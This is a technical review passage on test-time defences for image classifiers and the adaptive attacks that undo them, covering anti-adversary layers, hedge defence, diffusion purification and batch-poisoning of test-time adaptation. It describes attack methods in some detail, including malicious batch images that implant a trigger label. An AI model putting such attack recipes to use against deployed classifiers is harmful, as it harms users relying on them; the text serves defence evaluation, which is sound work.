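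On CIFAR-10, TLDR reached a robust accuracy of 73.9%. This measure counts rejecting an altered picture as a success and rejecting a clean one as an error, so the figure is not comparable with the 54.1% for retraining without abstention. TLDR rejected 20.8% of its inputs. If nearly all of these were altered pictures, it labelled about 53% of the batch correctly, which is close to the result without abstention. Adversarial training with abstention but no retraining scored 63.4% on the measure that gave TLDR 73.9%. Adding the test pictures to TLDR's training raised its score only from 72.5% to 73.9%, so most of the rest of its gain over adversarial training probably again comes from secrecy.

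The attack also had to account for abstention. GMSA with the usual loss left TLDR at 85.3%, because many of the perturbed inputs lay near the decision boundary, where the defence rejects them. The attack that lowered this to 73.9% favoured perturbed inputs that were both mislabelled and far from the boundary. A later version of the work, *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024), reports 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100.

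### Malicious pictures in a shared batch

In the attacks described so far, the attacker perturbs the pictures they want misclassified. In a shared batch, an attacker can also submit pictures to change the labels the classifier gives to other people's pictures. This is impossible with a static classifier that handles each picture separately. The clean accuracy of a batch defence therefore depends on what else is in the batch, and a test on entirely clean batches measures only the favourable case.

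Most of the evidence comes from test-time adaptation, which updates a classifier on unlabelled test pictures to help it handle fog, blur or a new camera. These methods are not meant to stop attacks, but many work much like DENT, adjusting batch-normalisation layers to make predictions more confident. These layers often standardise each picture's features using the mean and spread of the whole batch, so a few extreme pictures can shift the features of all the others.

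*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduced the distribution invading attack, which places a small share of malicious images in a batch to take control of the adaptation. The attacker must know the current network and have access to other users' images. Another attack, TePA, prepares its images on a substitute network, and according to *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), these images work against several adaptation methods.

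Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, assume an attacker who knows the network as first released, but not the adaptation method or anyone else's pictures. The attacker tries to create a backdoor that gives triggered pictures a chosen label, without touching the training data. The attacker assembles practice batches from their own pictures, puts the trigger on some, leaves others clean, and perturbs the rest by up to 16/255. The attacker then tunes these perturbations until the triggered pictures get the chosen label while the predictions for the clean ones change as little as possible.

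On a version of CIFAR-10 with added blur, noise and similar damage, 79% to 96% of triggered pictures received the attacker's chosen label, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. Without the malicious pictures, the trigger worked on fewer than 4% of them. On a similar version of ImageNet, the attack succeeded 88% to 97% of the time. The mix of predicted labels hardly changed, so an operator without true labels would have trouble noticing the attack.

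Two existing protections helped only partly. Using the median of the batch instead of the mean left the attack's success rate at around 80%. Averaging the network's weights over time reduced it to about 13%, but it rose to about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious pictures.

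## 2021–2025: adjusting one input, or using statistics of the whole classifier

Batch defences let an attacker spoil the labels of other people's pictures. A defence that treats each picture separately avoids this, but it has no batch to learn from, so many designers have turned to the classifier itself for extra information. Some use a local search, which queries the classifier at points around the incoming picture and moves the picture to a better point before labelling it. Others gather statistics about the classifier beforehand and apply them to every picture.

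### Raising confidence in the current label

PGD lowers a classifier's confidence in the true label. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed doing the opposite. Their anti-adversary layer takes the label ŷ(x) that the static classifier f gives to the picture, and looks for a shift γ that makes f more confident in it:

g(x) = f(x + γ), where γ minimises L(f(x + γ), ŷ(x)).

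The search starts at γ = 0 and usually takes two steps of

γ ← γ − 0.15 · sign( ∇_γ L(f(x + γ), ŷ(x)) ).

Together these can move a colour value by up to 76 brightness levels, while the attacker can move it by at most 8. The layer needs no training and hardly affects clean accuracy. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy stayed at 88.25%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53% to 79.21%.

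This gain cannot be real, because the layer does not move the decision boundary. In a two-class problem, let m(x) be the cat score minus the dog score. The layer pushes m further from zero without changing its sign, so g gives every picture the same label as f. A perturbation therefore fools g exactly when it fools f. Croce and colleagues saw a few labels change because of numerical error, but this stopped when they made the steps smaller.

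The layer does change the loss that the attacker tries to increase. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the lead, and its slope has size 1/(1 + eᵐ). At a lead of 0.5, the slope is 0.38. If the layer adds 10 to the lead, the slope falls to about 0.00003, and rounding errors can easily swamp it. On the other side of the boundary, a lead of −0.5 becomes −10.5. The loss is therefore almost flat until it jumps at the boundary, and the flat part gives the attacker little indication of where the jump is.

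Alfarra and colleagues noticed this weakness. They point out that any input that fools the static classifier also fools the defended one, and conclude that the static model's robust accuracy is a lower bound for the defended model's. Their argument actually gives an upper bound, and since the two models give every input the same label, their accuracies are equal. However, they consider a fully informed attacker the least realistic kind, and put more weight on attackers who can only send pictures to an online service and read the scores. Against one such attack, with 10,000 queries per picture, the layer raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7%.

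That protection works only if the attacker relies on scores. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% robust accuracy both with and without the layer. The designers had reported 79.2%. Perturbations computed on the static network reduced both versions to 63.7%. The designers had also tried a label-only attack, but it barely worked, leaving both versions at 86.0%, close to their clean accuracy. When Kulkarni and Weng later tested the layer on three other networks, its robust accuracy was within 0.01 points of the static figure each time. The layer also makes classification about eight times slower.

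### Moving away from every class at once

Hedge defence, which Boxi Wu and colleagues described in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as a Defense* (2021), can change the label. It raises the loss summed over all K classes:

maximise over δ: Σₖ L(f(x + δ), k), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

The defender takes 20 PGD steps from a random start. Wu and colleagues expected misclassified pictures to have stronger gradients than correctly classified ones, so the search would easily undermine wrong labels but have little effect on correct ones.

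The gradient of the sum shows how much depends on this expectation. If pₖ is the probability of class k and fₖ its raw score, the gradient is

Σₖ (K·pₖ − 1) ∇ₓ fₖ(x).

The search therefore raises the score of any class with more than an average share of the probability, and lowers the rest. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives an attacked cat picture a 60% probability of being a dog, 35% of being a cat, and 5% spread over the other classes. The weight is 5 for the dog, 2.5 for the cat and about −0.9 for each other class. The search pushes hardest towards the wrong label, so the cat overtakes the dog only if the cat's score responds much more strongly to changes in the pixels than the dog's does. The cat's score may often respond that strongly when the perturbation was computed on the static network, but an attacker who knows the defence can look for perturbations where it doesn't.

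Croce and colleagues had no official code, so they wrote their own version and tested it on a network with a static robust accuracy of 63.0%. The result depended heavily on how they prepared the perturbations:

| Attack on hedge defence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the static network, with clean copies where it failed | 69.2% |
| Perturbations that maximise the static network's loss on every picture | 65.9% |
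| Worst case after adding an attack through the defence | 61.0% |

The designers had reported 65.7%. To attack through the defence, Croce and colleagues replaced the defence's gradient with BPDA's approximation, averaged over four random starts, and shortened its search from 20 steps to 5 to save computation. They then tested the resulting perturbations on the full 20-step defence. On two other networks, robust accuracy was 59.2% and 45.2% with the defence, and 59.2% and 45.0% without it. In Kulkarni and Weng's tests, hedge defence changed robust accuracy by −0.4 to +0.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points. It made classification 46 times slower.

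### Purifying a picture without labels

Anti-adversary and hedge defence both steer by the class scores, which an attack has already corrupted. A defender can instead use a self-supervised task, one whose right answer needs no human label. Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision*, trained a classifier to give similar scores to two randomly altered copies of a picture, a₁(x) and a₂(x). At test time the defence changes the picture to reduce

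‖f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))‖₂.

The defence takes five steps within each of eleven different budgets and keeps the result with the smallest disagreement, which makes classification 518 times slower. Shi and colleagues reported 51.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a single-step attack. That attack often did more damage than PGD in their tests, which usually means PGD had no useful gradient.

Croce and colleagues reduced the figure to 3.7% with a 1,000-step attack. They averaged the gradients at the final, purified picture and all the intermediate ones, so that every stage of the purification moved towards a wrong label. Plain BPDA uses only the gradient at the final picture. The static network had scored 0.0%, so the defence added a little robustness, though far less than adversarial training would have. Agreement between two copies is weak evidence that a label is right, because an attacker only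 has to find a picture whose copies agree on a wrong label.

*Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao et al., 2021) compares the input with other pictures. An extra network, trained on the classifier's internal features, gives similar codes to altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar codes to copies of different pictures. At test time, the defence adjusts the input for 40 steps, pulling the codes of its copies together and pushing them away from the codes of the other pictures. Those pictures could in principle supply information that the input lacks, as in mixup inference, but in the released code they come from the same batch, so the attacker has perturbed them too.

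The designers reported 63.8% robust accuracy, using perturbations computed on the static network. Croce and colleagues measured 63.9% with the same kind of perturbations, while the static network alone scored 59.4%. When they attacked the whole defence, averaging over 16 random draws, robust accuracy fell to 58.4%. With the random numbers fixed it was 56.4%, so the randomness added about 2 points and the optimisation by itself seems to have made the network less robust. They used batches of 50 pictures instead of 512 to fit the defence on one processor, and acknowledge that this may have weakened the defence.

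They also built a version that kept the comparison pictures separate and hidden from the attacker. If those pictures supplied useful information, this version should have done better, but it did no better than the static network, even against perturbations computed without knowledge of the defence. The defence also made classification about 407 times slower.

### The other five defences

Croce and colleagues tested nine defences in all. One was the stabilising layer of Kang and colleagues, whose apparent gain came largely from clean pictures in the test. Zhuotong Chen and colleagues correct the activity of each layer so that a few typical directions can reconstruct it. Qian and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues each train a discriminator to recognise attacked pictures, then adjust the input until the discriminator classifies it as clean. Yoon and colleagues clean the input with a learned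 model of natural pictures, an early method related to purification with diffusion models.

| Defence, CIFAR-10 | Slower by | Robust, reported | Robust, re-measured | Robust, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, stabilising layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Zhuotong Chen and colleagues, corrected activity | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Qian and colleagues, discriminator | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
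| Hwang and colleagues, discriminator | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Yoon and colleagues, learned model of pictures | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

(The budget is 8/255, except for Zhuotong Chen and colleagues, where it is 2/255. They had claimed 50% at that budget, and 34.5% is what Croce and colleagues obtained when they repeated the original test.)

Zhuotong Chen and colleagues had argued that an adaptive attack on their defence was infeasible because computing the gradient of its optimisation was too difficult. But the defence only adds corrections to the network's activity, so an attacker can run the defence, treat the resulting corrections as constants, and take the gradient of the final pass. With this approximation, 20 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

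Hwang and colleagues' discriminator seemed to help on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% at a budget of 12/255. More attack steps lowered this to 25.0%. The static network was also unusually weak for an adversarially trained one, since Croce and colleagues got over 40% from standard adversarial training alone.

In five of the nine cases, the defence was added to an adversarially trained network that was already robust. It made the network slightly less robust in four of these cases and had no effect in the fifth, the anti-adversary layer. DENT, which adapts to a whole batch, had done little better. The other four defences started from networks with almost no robustness and made them more robust, but the best reached only 33.7%, well short of ordinary adversarial training. Croce and colleagues do not conclude that such defences must fail,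 and suggest that the extra computation might be worthwhile if it forced attackers to use even more.

### Defences that study the classifier beforehand

Some later defences use more than the neighbourhood of the input. Kulkarni and Weng silence internal units that matter little to the classifier's first guess. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) removes feature directions that contribute little to any class over the training set. Blau, Ganz and colleagues introduced TETRA in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*. It changes the image towards each class in turn and chooses the class that needs the smallest change. They later presented the method again as CODIP in *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification*.

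No outside group seems to have re-tested these methods, so the figures below all come from their designers. Each row gives an adversarially trained network's results before and after the defence was added.

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Perturbations computed on | Slower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing units | 88.71% → 88.61% | 57.72% → 59.41% | static and defended networks | 2× |
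| Removing feature directions | 89.69% → 89.60% | 59.53% → 60.72% | defended network | 1× |
| Changing towards each class | 87.33% → 85.00% | 60.77% → 66.86% | static network only | 126× |

The largest gain comes from the weakest test.

### Silencing unimportant units

Kulkarni and Weng measure how much a class depends on a unit by switching the unit off. The importance of unit j to class c is

average over pictures of class c of [ f_c(x) − f_c⁽⁻ʲ⁾(x) ],

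where f_c⁽⁻ʲ⁾ is the score for class c with unit j switched off. Ranking 512 units in this way takes about 28 minutes, and the defender does it only once. A quicker method takes two minutes. It uses CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, to compare the pictures that activate a unit with the name of each class.

To classify a picture, the defence then runs the network twice:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the attacker's budget, run the network, and sharpen the class probabilities until nearly all the weight is on one class.
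2. Run the original picture, but in a late layer keep only the units most important to that class. On CIFAR-10 the defence keeps 50 of 512 or 640 units.

The idea came from measurements on five adversarially trained networks. Successful PGD attacks lowered the activity of units important to the true class by 33% on average, raised the activity of units important to the wrong label by about as much, and hardly changed other units. If the image shows a cat and the network predicts "cat", silencing all but the cat units should therefore remove most of what the attacker added. If the network predicts "dog", the defence silences the evidence for the cat instead.

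Kulkarni and Weng saw this danger and added the noise to make the first guess harder to control. Their tests on one network separate the effect of the noise from that of the ranking:

| Units kept | Robust accuracy without noise | Robust accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56.12% | 56.14% |
| 50 at random for each class | 56.12% | 56.15% |
| 50 by the CLIP ranking | 56.12% | 57.46% |
| 50 by switching units off | 56.12% | 57.88% |

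Without noise, the ranking does not help against an attacker who copies perturbations from the static network, because a wrong first guess leads to a wrong mask. Noise alone does not help either. Only the combination of local noise and global statistics improves accuracy, by 1 to 2 points, and the upper figure is probably a little too high. Kulkarni and Weng count a picture as correct only if it survives all nine of their attacks, so accuracy under any one attack should be at least as high. Yet elsewhere they report a lower figure, 57.32%, for this version under just one of the nine. Fresh noise in a separate run may explain the difference, but using the lower figure would shrink the gain to about 1.2 points.

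The gains on other networks were similar, at 0.9 to 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 to 3.0 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, they were 0.6 to 0.9 points. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the slower ranking did not reduce clean accuracy, but the CLIP ranking lowered it by about 1.5 points, perhaps because each unit matters to many classes on ImageNet and the CLIP comparison captures this poorly.

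Three of the nine attacks ran against the full defence, and the other six used perturbations computed on the static network. Under AutoAttack alone, the defence had gained 3.4 points on the network in the table, and the wider set of attacks removed about half of that gain. The perturbations from the static network were the most effective. They left 57.3% of pictures correctly labelled, compared with 60.5% for a version of PGD that averaged over 20 draws of the defence's noise.

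An attack on the full defence did less damage than an oblivious one, which suggests that a stronger attack exists. The sharpened probabilities may give the attacker little gradient through the first guess. RayS reduced the static network's accuracy to 61.7% but left the defended network at 85.0%, almost its clean accuracy, probably because the noise made the labels inconsistent near the boundary. The whole defence depends on the first guess, but none of the nine attacks concentrates on making that guess wrong over many draws of the noise.

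Kulkarni and Weng offer evidence against masked gradients. AutoAttack lowered accuracy more than its black-box component did alone, the loss surface looked smooth, and giving AutoAttack more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by less than a point. These checks make a collapse like that of the purification defences unlikely, but a gain of one or two points could still disappear.

### Removing weak feature directions

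Most image classifiers end with a simple linear step. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features φ(x), and the score for class c is β_c · φ(x), where β_c is a list of weights. Singh and colleagues change only these weights. They first compute the matrix

Σ = average over training pictures of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ,

and find its eigenvectors uᵢ, which are directions in feature space at right angles to each other. The eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the training pictures activate direction uᵢ. Each direction then gets a score for each class:

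s_c(uᵢ) = λᵢ (β_c · uᵢ)².

On CIFAR-10 the defender keeps the ten highest-scoring directions for each class, collects them in a matrix U, and replaces the weights β with UUᵀβ.

A direction with λ = 4 and a weight of 0.5 has a score of 4 × 0.5² = 1, while one with λ = 0.01 and a weight of 3 has a score of 0.01 × 3² = 0.09. Natural pictures hardly activate the second direction, so removing it reduces clean accuracy only slightly. But if an attacker moves the features by one unit in that direction, the class score changes by 3, compared with 0.5 in the first direction.

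Singh and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on how well a class score withstands attack. For any set of eigenvector directions the defender keeps, the bound is the sum of their scores s_c minus a penalty. The penalty depends on the attacker's budget and on how quickly the features change with the image, but not on which directions are kept. If the defender removes some directions, the bound is therefore highest when the ones kept have the highest scores. But no score is negative, so keeping every direction always gives a bound at least as high, and the case for removing any of them rests on experiments.

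The experiments are easier to trust than those on most test-time defences. The defender edits the last layer once, before any picture arrives, which leaves an ordinary, deterministic network with usable gradients that AutoAttack can target directly. On the adversarially trained network in the comparison above, robust accuracy rose by 1.2 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.09 points. On CIFAR-100, another network gained 0.2 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.65 points of clean accuracy. Adjusting the number of directions increased the robust gains to 1.5 and 0.8 points, but choosing that number by its results makes these gains look larger than they would on new pictures.

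On an ordinarily trained network, projection lowered clean accuracy from 95.28% to 88.53% and raised accuracy under PGD only from 1.02% to 4.35%. Projection can remove fragile directions but doesn't create robust ones, so it relies on the network already having some.

Singh and colleagues also report gains of 1 to 2 points under PGD on four smaller networks with different kinds of adversarial training. In one check, they tested the original networks on perturbations computed against the edited ones. Accuracy fell to 3.9% on one network, compared with 40.0% under a direct PGD attack, and fell by 7 to 9 points on two others. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that the edited networks are stronger. It also means that PGD had missed most of the successful perturbations on at least one original network. This casts doubt on the PGD baselines, so the AutoAttack results are a better guide to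 the size of the gain.

They also tried a transductive version, which recomputes the directions from the test pictures. Under perturbations from the static networks, it was slightly more robust than the fixed version on one network and slightly less robust on the other three. Clean accuracy fell by nearly 2 points on two of the networks. Information from the test pictures made little difference once the defender had the training set, as in Palumbo and colleagues' retraining experiments.

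Singh and colleagues included two older defences in their AutoAttack test. The static network scored 59.53%, compared with 58.70% with the anti-adversary layer and 57.23% with the stabilising layer of Kang and colleagues.

### Measuring the distance to each class

Following the gradients of an adversarially trained network towards a class such as "toucan" gradually adds features to a picture that a person would recognise as belonging to a toucan, while following those of an ordinary network adds what looks like noise. Blau and colleagues use this property to classify pictures. An attacked picture of a cat still looks like a cat, so turning it into a convincing cat should take a smaller change than turning it into a convincing dog.

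For each class i, the defence looks for a change T that minimises

L(f(x + T), i) + γ‖T‖₂².

The loss moves the picture towards class i, and the other term keeps the change small. Without that term, the picture could become a quite different example of the class. The defence takes 30 steps for each class, all of the same length before any clipping of the colour values. It uses the classifier to guide these steps, but returns the class with the smallest final ‖T‖₂ as the label.

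This defence is only loosely global, because it uses no other pictures and no precomputed statistics. But it draws on what the classifier has learned about every class, and it can move the picture well beyond its immediate surroundings. It depends entirely on adversarial training, and reached only about 1% robust accuracy on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

Clean accuracy falls more than with the other two methods. It fell by 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-10, and from 62.40% to 55.18% on one CIFAR-100 network. The full method is too slow for ImageNet's thousand classes, so Blau and colleagues consider only the 20 classes with the highest predicted probabilities. With this restriction, clean accuracy on one ImageNet network fell from 68.41% to 60.44%, while accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 37.80% to 48.44%. A larger step size increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, so the user can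 choose the balance without retraining.

They compared the method with DRQ, a local defence by Schwinn and colleagues that examines how stable the classifier's decisions are around the input. On the CIFAR-10 network in the comparison above, DRQ reached 66.23% robust accuracy and lost 0.16 points of clean accuracy, while the class-conditioned method reached 66.86% and lost 2.33 points. DRQ therefore achieved almost all of the same gain from the neighbourhood of the input, with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. The class-conditioned method had a larger advantage against a kind of perturbation that the network had not been trained on. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the static network scored 35.01%, DRQ 44.56% and the class-conditioned method 53.02%.

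All these figures come from oblivious attacks. Blau and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the static classifier, applied the defence to the results, and called an attack on the defence itself "computationally impossible". They put a white-box test in an appendix. Their defence makes classification on CIFAR-10 126 to 240 times slower, but Croce and colleagues had already attacked defences that made it 407 and 518 times slower. If Blau and colleagues kept AutoAttack's default setting, which leaves many pictures unaltered, only about 27% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures were perturbed.

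Suppose AutoAttack has pushed an image of a cat just across the boundary into the dog region. Turning the image into a convincing cat takes a change of length 1.2, and a convincing dog takes 1.5. The defence chooses the class that needs the smaller change, so it correctly answers "cat". Going further would not improve AutoAttack's result, because the static network already classifies the image as a dog. An adaptive attacker who knew the rule would use the rest of the budget to shorten the change needed for a convincing dog and lengthen the one needed for a convincing cat. Even without gradients through the defence, the attacker might achieve some of this with perturbations that make the static network as confident as possible in the wrong class.

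Blau and colleagues designed one attack for the fast version, which pushes the true class off the shortlist of 20. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet by about 2.5 points, much less than the defence had gained. But the attack does not try to influence the comparison of distances.

A further test used perturbations computed on other networks, with a budget of 16/255. On one ImageNet network, three such attacks lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points, and the defence of Blau and colleagues recovered 1.3 to 2.0 points, or 13% to 17% of the loss. It had recovered 35% of the loss under AutoAttack on a similar network. The comparison is rough because the budgets and test pictures differ, but it suggests that the defence works best on perturbations that only just cross the static network's boundary.

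## 2021–2026: cleaning inputs with a diffusion model

Purification with a generative model cleans a picture using a second network, which has learned separately what natural pictures look like, because a classifier that the picture has already fooled is a poor guide. In 2022, after the early attempt by Yoon and colleagues, Weili Nie and colleagues used a diffusion model as the second network. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a few points above adversarial training with a classifier of the same design. Their defence, DiffPure, became the usual target for later attacks, and most of this section is about how much of that reported accuracy was real.

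### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise, usually over 1,000 steps. Step t turns the picture into

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · noise,

where βₜ rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. Together, the steps turn the original picture x into the mixture that diffusion-denoised smoothing also uses,

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise,

where ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps. A network ε_θ receives xₜ and t during training and learns to predict the noise. DiffPure uses a continuous version of this process, but it works in much the same way:

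1. Add noise to the input up to step t*, which is 100 on CIFAR-10.
2. Remove the predicted noise step by step, from t* back to 0.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

With αₜ = 1 − βₜ, fresh noise z and a small scale σₜ, each denoising step is

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · ( xₜ − (βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ) + σₜz.

Unlike diffusion-denoised smoothing, which takes a single denoising step, DiffPure takes about a hundred and has no certificate.

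The method is local because it uses no test pictures other than the one being cleaned, but it is also global because each denoising step moves that picture towards what the model learned from a whole dataset. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on different data. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gave 90.8% clean accuracy and 35.5% robust accuracy, while one trained on pictures of food gave 82.8% and 7.7%. A third, trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, did about as well as the first. Adding and removing noise therefore helps little unless the model was trained on the kind of picture it is cleaning.

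### How much noise to add

At t* = 100, ᾱ is about 0.90, so the noisy picture is roughly 0.95x + 0.32 · noise. Diffusion models usually scale colour values to between −1 and 1, so this is like adding noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels. At t* = 200, the standard deviation is about 92 levels. The attacker may change each value by at most 8 levels.

Nie and colleagues proved that noisy clean pictures and noisy attacked pictures become harder to tell apart as t* grows, but at 100 steps they can still be easy to tell apart. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation that uses the whole budget has a length of 1.74, about ten times the noise's standard deviation of 0.17 in any one direction. Randomised smoothing would need about six times as much noise to give a useful guarantee against a perturbation of that length. Most of DiffPure's protection must therefore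 come from the denoiser, which should leave out patterns that natural pictures lack. But the denoiser is also a neural network, and an attacker can look for patterns that it preserves.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied t* from 30 to 300 steps. Clean accuracy fell as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell. In one comparison, robust accuracy was 44.8% at 100 steps and 50.4% at 200. Too much noise erases the features that distinguish one class from another, and the denoiser may then produce a convincing image of the wrong class. Averaging the predictions over 40 purifications raised clean accuracy at 200 steps by 8.2 points and left robust accuracy about the same, but it multiplied the defender's computation by 40.

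A defender can also preserve more of the picture by steering the denoising back towards the input. GDMP, a defence by Wang and colleagues, does this with a measure of similarity between the two. Lee and Kim tested it with the approximate attack its designers had used and with a stronger one:

| GDMP on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | BPDA attack | Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
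| No steering | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Steering by squared pixel difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Steering by structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Steering the image back toward the input raised clean accuracy by up to 6 points but lowered robust accuracy by over 30 points, because it also brought back the perturbation. The drop in robust accuracy did not show up at all under the weaker attack.

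DiffPure labelled 89.02% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 95% for the same classifier without a defence. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported 67.79% clean accuracy and 40.93% robust accuracy. The clean accuracy is about 8 points below the usual figure for an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Attacking through the denoising steps

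To attack DiffPure directly, PGD needs the gradient through every denoising step. Ordinary software stores the network's activations from each step until it has computed the gradient, and a hundred passes through a large network fill a graphics processor's memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards from the purified picture. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but the numerical solver introduces errors.

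Lee and Kim attacked a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise as the full diffusion process in fewer, larger steps. An attacker can compute an ordinary gradient through this shorter process and use the resulting perturbation against the full one. They ran 200 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 random draws at each step (EOT). On 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the surrogate.

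The choice of attack also mattered. AutoAttack with the surrogate left 63.60% of pictures correctly labelled, 17 points more than PGD. Against a random defence, a single wrong label may be due to chance, so an attack that stops at the first wrong label can leave a perturbation that usually fails, whereas PGD continues to optimise the perturbation after that point.

Even 46.84% is far better than the undefended classifier, which scores about 0% under attack. But Lee and Kim list an adversarially trained network of the same design with 66.01% robust and 87.51% clean accuracy. They also put the diffusion model in front of two adversarially trained networks:

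| Static network, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | No purification | t* = 100 | t* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, a form of adversarial training | 55.3% | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| Network by Gowal and colleagues | 69.0% | 58.2% | 53.0% |

Purification made both classifiers less robust. Räber and colleagues had earlier found that realistic compression did the same to eleven robust classifiers. The purifier changes the adversarial images that these networks were trained to resist, and it adds another network for the attacker to exploit.

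In the same year Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, attacked the denoiser as well as the classifier. The classifier's loss comes at the end of a computation thousands of layers deep, so its gradient may shrink to almost nothing or explode on the way back. They therefore added a second loss that measures how far the picture on its way back from the noise, x′ₜ, differs from the picture on its way in, xₜ:

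maximise L_classifier + λ · (weighted average over t of the distance between xₜ and x′ₜ).

The extra term gives the attack a usable signal at intermediate steps and pushes the denoiser towards a bad reconstruction. To save memory, the attack stores only the intermediate images and recomputes the network's activations one segment at a time. Kang and colleagues report that the attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% on CIFAR-10, and from 40.93% to 28.13% on ImageNet. They also found that the defence worked best with a moderate t*, because the attacker gets better gradients when there is little noise, and a lot of noise causes the classifier to make too many mistakes even without an attack.

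Their robust accuracy figures are all multiples of 1/128, and most are multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from 64 to 128 images. With 64 images, a result near 50% can vary by 12 percentage points either way by chance, so the close agreement with Lee and Kim's 46.84% is partly luck.

A test by defenders also showed the adjoint method's weakness. In *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) called the adjoint solver once for each of the 100 denoising steps instead of once for the whole process. This lowered DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 76.56% to 64.06%. The test used 64 pictures, so the drop amounts to eight pictures, but it is consistent with the larger tests.

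### Attacks outside the usual budget

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) argued that earlier evaluations computed gradients through the purifier incorrectly, which made the defence look stronger. They also criticised the evaluations for testing each attacked picture with only one random purification, since an attacker can often resubmit a picture that fails. They recommended a majority vote over several purified copies and designed an attack meant to defeat purification even with the vote.

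That attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes over large areas, and limits them by how different two pictures look to people instead of by the 8/255 rule. Such changes resemble natural variation in light or colour, so a denoiser trained on natural pictures is less likely to remove them. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, ran the attack on a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model, EDM, and measured a robust accuracy of 0.0%. A single denoising step also gave 0.0%. They used only 64 pictures in each of three trials, but the small sample hardly matters when no picture was classified correctly under attack.

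The result is not comparable with the 46.84%, because the attacker's perturbations were limited in a different way, but it weakens one of the main arguments for purification. Adversarial training prepares a network for a particular kind of perturbation, whereas a purifier should work against any kind because it restores natural images. However, the purifier does not remove a perturbation that already looks natural.

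### Exact gradients at constant memory

Du and colleagues returned to the usual budget and removed the approximations. Their method, MEFA, first runs the purifier forwards and saves the picture and the random noise at each step, but not the network's internal activity. It then goes back through the steps one at a time. For each step it repeats the forward computation D from the saved picture and noise, computes the gradient, and discards everything else:

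∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂D(xₜ, zₜ)/∂xₜ.

This method applies the ordinary chain rule, so the gradient is exact apart from rounding. The graphics memory needed for the gradient does not grow with the number of steps, but the attack takes about twice as long because it computes each step twice. DiffAttack had used a similar technique to limit memory use, but according to Du and colleagues it still relied on adjoint gradients against DiffPure.

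Du and colleagues also tested perturbations separately from the attack that made them, by saving the final perturbation and averaging the classifier's scores over 50 new purifications. Testing during the attack can exaggerate its success, because purification is random and the attack gets several tries. If purification fails on a certain attacked picture 20% of the time, an attack that tests the picture once after each of ten steps, and stops at the first failure, has an 89% chance of recording a success.

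| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients (Nie and colleagues) | 512 | 70.64% |
| PGD, surrogate process (Lee and Kim) | 512 | 46.84% |
| DiffAttack, as first reported | probably 64–128 | 46.88% |
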